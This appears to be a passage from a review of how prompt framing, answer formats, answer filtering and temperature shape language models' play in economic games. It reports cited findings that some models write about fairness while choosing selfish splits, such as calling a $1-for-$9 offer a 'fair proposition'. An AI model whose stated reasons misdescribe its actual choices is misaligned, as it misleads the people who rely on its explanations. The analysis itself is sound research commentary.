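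Sakai and colleagues then changed one score at a time. When they set agreeableness to 1 and left the other scores unchanged, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with a program that always did. Defecting ten times against a partner that always cooperates is exploitation, yet Sakai and colleagues write that the models did not clearly exploit their partners, and suggest RLHF as a possible reason. If RLHF did train these models not to exploit others, changing one number in the prompt was enough to override that training.

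### Layout, story and opponent

A model can be expected to play selfishly when a prompt tells it to. Claims about a model's character are harder to defend when its play also changes greatly because the same instructions are presented differently. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing player in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each layout, and its cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of them.

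Neither fairness nor selfishness can explain this difference, because both versions of the description meant the same thing. But this was the largest effect Ye and colleagues found, and the same change moved another of their four models by only 1 point. Sensitivity to a given kind of change therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

Some results hold even when the prompt is completely rewritten. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) turned a public goods game into a story about members of a community who invest in a shared project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of the maximum in the original version and 94.0% in the story. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed somewhat more in the story but still tended to defect. Here the choice of model mattered more than the wording, though the story version was run only once. In Affonso's games, however, Llama 3.3 70B mostly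 defected.

People also react to how experimenters present a game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people's rate of cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name referred to a community or a market. But a human player would hardly treat "BTC" and "Bitcoin" differently, or cooperate much less because a description had bullet points.

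A prompt can also change how the model's partner is described. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models either that their partner was "another AI agent" or that it was the same model as themselves. The second description was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. The models played 20 rounds of a two-player public goods game, and each could contribute up to 10 points per round. The system prompt told each model to prioritize collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave no such instruction.

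When both players had the collective instruction, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less if told they were playing themselves. When both had the selfish instruction, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. One possible explanation is that a selfish player expects a copy to make the same choice, which makes cooperation profitable. But when neither player had an instruction, the effect was half a point or less. The partner's name evidently mattered mainly in combination with other parts of the prompt.

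A second experiment casts doubt on even this limited effect. Long and Teplica rephrased the prompts, stopped repeating the rules before each round and no longer asked for reasons. Most differences shrank and some changed sign. When a selfish Claude Sonnet 4 faced a collectively minded partner, telling it that the partner was itself raised contributions by 3.9 points in the first experiment but lowered them by 0.3 in the second. Because they made all three changes at once, the experiment can't show which one was responsible. The repeated rules may have contributed. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4's output mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted it as emphasizing competition.

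Testing Gu's claim that chatbots identify as human therefore requires comparing how they play against human and AI opponents with several prompt wordings, because one wording may produce a large difference that another removes.

### What models write and what they choose

RLHF rewards written answers, so it could teach a model to write about fairness without making its choices any fairer. The responders in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment seem to behave this way. The model wrote a short justification after each decision. Between levels 1 and 5, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, while the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Across the five levels, selfish language had a correlation of 0.89 with selfish offers but only 0.37 with responders' decisions. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts changed the responders' justifications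 but not their decisions.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. Acceptance did change, rising from 69% to 92% and then falling to 75%, and these changes might follow the descriptions. A fair-minded person may refuse €8 to punish greed, while a moderately selfish one may take the money. The level 5 description adds that the person may enjoy other people's suffering, and such a person may refuse €8 to deprive the proposer of €32. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training may make the models resist extreme selfishness. But at level 5 the models kept €32 for themselves in 83% of their own proposals, which shows little sign of resistance.

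The flat average also hides differences between models. Five accepted every offer at every level, while others changed their decisions considerably and in different directions. All responders also faced the same offer of 20%, so the experiment could miss changes in the smallest share a model would accept. If a personality prompt lowered that share from 15% to 5%, the model would accept the offer in both cases.

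More explicit prompts did change responders' choices. Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models descriptions that explained what each personality implied for the decision, for example that €8 is better than nothing. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance then rose from −0.29 to 0.46, but all five models' acceptance rates ended up further from the human rates.

How people behaved as responders in this comparison is unclear. According to the paper's introduction, more selfish people are more willing to accept the unequal split, but its figures show acceptance falling steeply as selfishness rises. This could be because the human data record refusals and the analysis treats them as acceptances. Until someone resolves this, the close match between the average acceptance rates of models (80%) and people (81%) deserves little weight.

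Araujo and Uhlig found the reverse mismatch among proposers. Many models moved away from equal splits when the stake or the opponent changed but kept writing about fairness, mostly as a way to get an offer accepted. In one answer, Mistral 7B called it a "fair proposition" to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. A model's use of the word "fair" is therefore weak evidence of how it split the money, and even weaker evidence of whether a preference for fairness produced the split.

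A polite, fairness-minded style is probably the most plausible effect of RLHF in all these experiments, since raters see this style when they compare answers. It is also the part of an answer that gives the weakest evidence of humanlike play, because people in economic games usually just choose an amount.

### Answer formats and discarded answers

Researchers often require answers in JSON, a format that labels each value so that a program can read it. This could make a model commit to one number when it would otherwise have hedged or asked a question, or it could make the task look like a calculation. Either effect might change the offers, though it isn't clear in which direction. Araujo and Uhlig required JSON throughout, as did Ma. Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely and then had the same model convert its answer into JSON. This keeps the format from influencing the choice,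 but a model might misread its own vague answer as an equal split. None of the three studies compared choices with and without JSON.

Araujo and Uhlig's prompts also asked "and why?". A player who must justify a choice has a reason to pick one that is easy to defend, such as half on grounds of fairness or the minimum on grounds of game theory. The question could therefore make choices more extreme, but Araujo and Uhlig did not test prompts without it. Cook and colleagues tested prompts with and without the question and found that it made little difference in the ordinary dictator game, though it could matter in a disguised one.

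Araujo and Uhlig required models to give a reason before their offer and limited most of them to 200 tokens. They discarded answers that reached the limit before stating an offer, so their data may contain too many quick, standard answers and too few from long deliberation. They allowed the DeepSeek model 2,000 tokens because it reasons at length. They did not report how the limit affected the offers.

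The discarded answers do not look like a random sample. For five of the six models, the number of usable offers is a multiple of 50, such as 1,200 or 1,450, and the runs were done in batches of 50. Scattered errors would rarely leave such round totals, so whole batches were probably discarded. The DeepSeek model also seems to have no usable answers as a responder in one of the four pairings of people and AIs. If a model fails mainly at certain stakes or with certain opponents, its average describes only the situations where it gave usable answers.

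Ma's filter could have an even stronger effect. Each model had to calculate both players' final payoffs, and Ma kept only trials with correct arithmetic. Llama 3.1 70B passed in 96% of trials, but Qwen 2.5 7B in only 5%. The arithmetic is simplest when the dictator gives nothing, and probably easier for half than for an amount such as 37%. The filter might therefore remove many of the intermediate gifts and create some of the clustering at nothing and half. Llama 3.1 70B, which lost the fewest trials, did have the most continuous distribution, but one model is weak evidence. Comparing the gifts in the discarded and kept trials would show whether the filter contributed to the clustering.

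### Round numbers and suggested answers

A model that is unsure what to do may choose an equal split because it is in the middle of the scale, and researchers may then mistake this for a preference for equality. Einwiller and colleagues tested amounts with as many as 20 decimal places, for which an equal split is not a round number. Most models still typically chose an equal split, so they were not just picking a familiar sum of money. They could still have chosen half because it is the simplest fraction, whatever the amount.

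A short list of options can also make a model seem more or less like people than it is. Ferraz and colleagues let players offer only 50% or 20%. A player who wanted to give 40%, close to the human average, would have to pick one of these, presumably 50%. Such a test can show whether a model leans towards fairness, but not whether its offers are distributed like people's.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that models assigned a higher probability to a value when the prompt filled it in as the default. It tested this in two games, one about taking from a shared resource and the other about contributing to a common project. The effect was stronger when the scale had many steps than when it had few, and weaker when the wording merely permitted the default. A model could assign the default a high probability with one wording and almost none after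 a trivial rephrasing, so susceptibility depended on the combination of model and prompt.

An example answer in a prompt could act like a default. A researcher who illustrates the format with "offer: 5" may push offers towards five. Araujo and Uhlig avoided this by using placeholders instead of numbers in their template.

### Temperature, reasoning and probabilities

When a model generates text, its sampling temperature determines how much chance affects the answer. If a model gives option *i* a probability p(i) at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is

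p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the options. Suppose a model offers half with a probability of 70% and nothing with a probability of 30%. At T = 0.8, it offers half 74% of the time, and at T = 0.2 almost 99% of the time. A low temperature therefore makes a model look more consistent, and it can move the average offer as well. It has much the same effect as the narrowing that preference training can cause, so comparisons of spread are fair only at the same temperature.

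Ferraz and colleagues compared these two settings and found almost no difference. Fair offers changed by 0.2 percentage points on average and acceptances by 1.3. The formula may explain this, because a model that already prefers one option with a probability of 99% chooses it nearly every time at either setting. Twelve of the 17 models made selfish offers in more than 99% of trials at the highest levels of selfishness. The result may not hold when a model is less certain. In Ma's experiment, the Llama models gave more at a higher temperature, while GPT-4o gave less.

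A model's written reasoning can affect its choice only if the reasoning comes first. Unlike Araujo and Uhlig, Ferraz and colleagues asked for the decision first, so their models' justifications could not have influenced it. Comparing language and choices across these studies therefore mixes reasoning that could have shaped the choice with justifications written afterwards. Reasoning first might push a model towards the payoff-maximizing benchmark by making it work through the game, or towards fairness if the reasoning starts from fairness. Long and Teplica removed the reasoning but also changed the wording, so the effect of the reasoning alone is unknown. Affonso found that longer reasoning had little effect on cooperation in two models.

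Most studies of play count generated answers, which can miss rare choices. If a model would keep all the money 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will contain no such case, and its distribution will look narrower than it is. Token probabilities show rare answers directly, which is how *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* could detect gradual effects of a default. But probabilities measured before any reasoning may not match the choice the model makes after reasoning. The probability of one choice can also be split among several ways of writing it, such as "5", "$5" and "half".

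For predictions, the method of getting an answer from the model matters at least as much. Hu and colleagues got better forecasts from aligned models by asking for percentages, and chat templates accounted for part of the base models' advantage in other studies. An experiment that compares a base model's probabilities with an aligned model's generated text would measure the difference between the methods as well as the difference between the models.

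### What prompt sensitivity proves

These results undermine any claim that a model has a fixed level of generosity or cooperation. GPT-5 cooperates with a cooperative partner either never or almost always, depending on a personality score. The results also undermine claims that models resemble people. Across 17 models, fair offers fall from 91% to 17% depending on the description in the prompt, so an experimenter can match almost any human average by choosing a suitable description.

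Training may have created this sensitivity to the prompt, so these results do not show that RLHF has no effect. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, and raters reward answers that do what the prompt asks, so the reward for an offer depends on the prompt. Suppose a starting model offers half 60% of the time when the prompt describes a generous person and 40% of the time when it describes a selfish one. If the choice that fits the description gets 3 more points of reward and β is 1, the tilt formula turns these rates into 97% and 3%. The gap between the prompts grows from 20 points to 94, and the model makes nearly the same choice every time it sees a given prompt.

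GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 showed this pattern when they switched from always offering half to never doing so. But a base model might also switch, since a story about a ruthless person is more likely to continue with a selfish act. None of the personality experiments included base models, so we can't tell from them whether RLHF caused the switch. In either case, averaging the offers across prompts would hide the switch, which is the main effect.

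In the dictator game, most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested typically gave half across ten neutral wordings and eight system prompts, including an empty one, so no particular phrase or persona can explain the equal split. The task itself might, because asking a model to "distribute" money between two players already suggests giving some to each. Apart from this, the likely sources are the training text and post-training.
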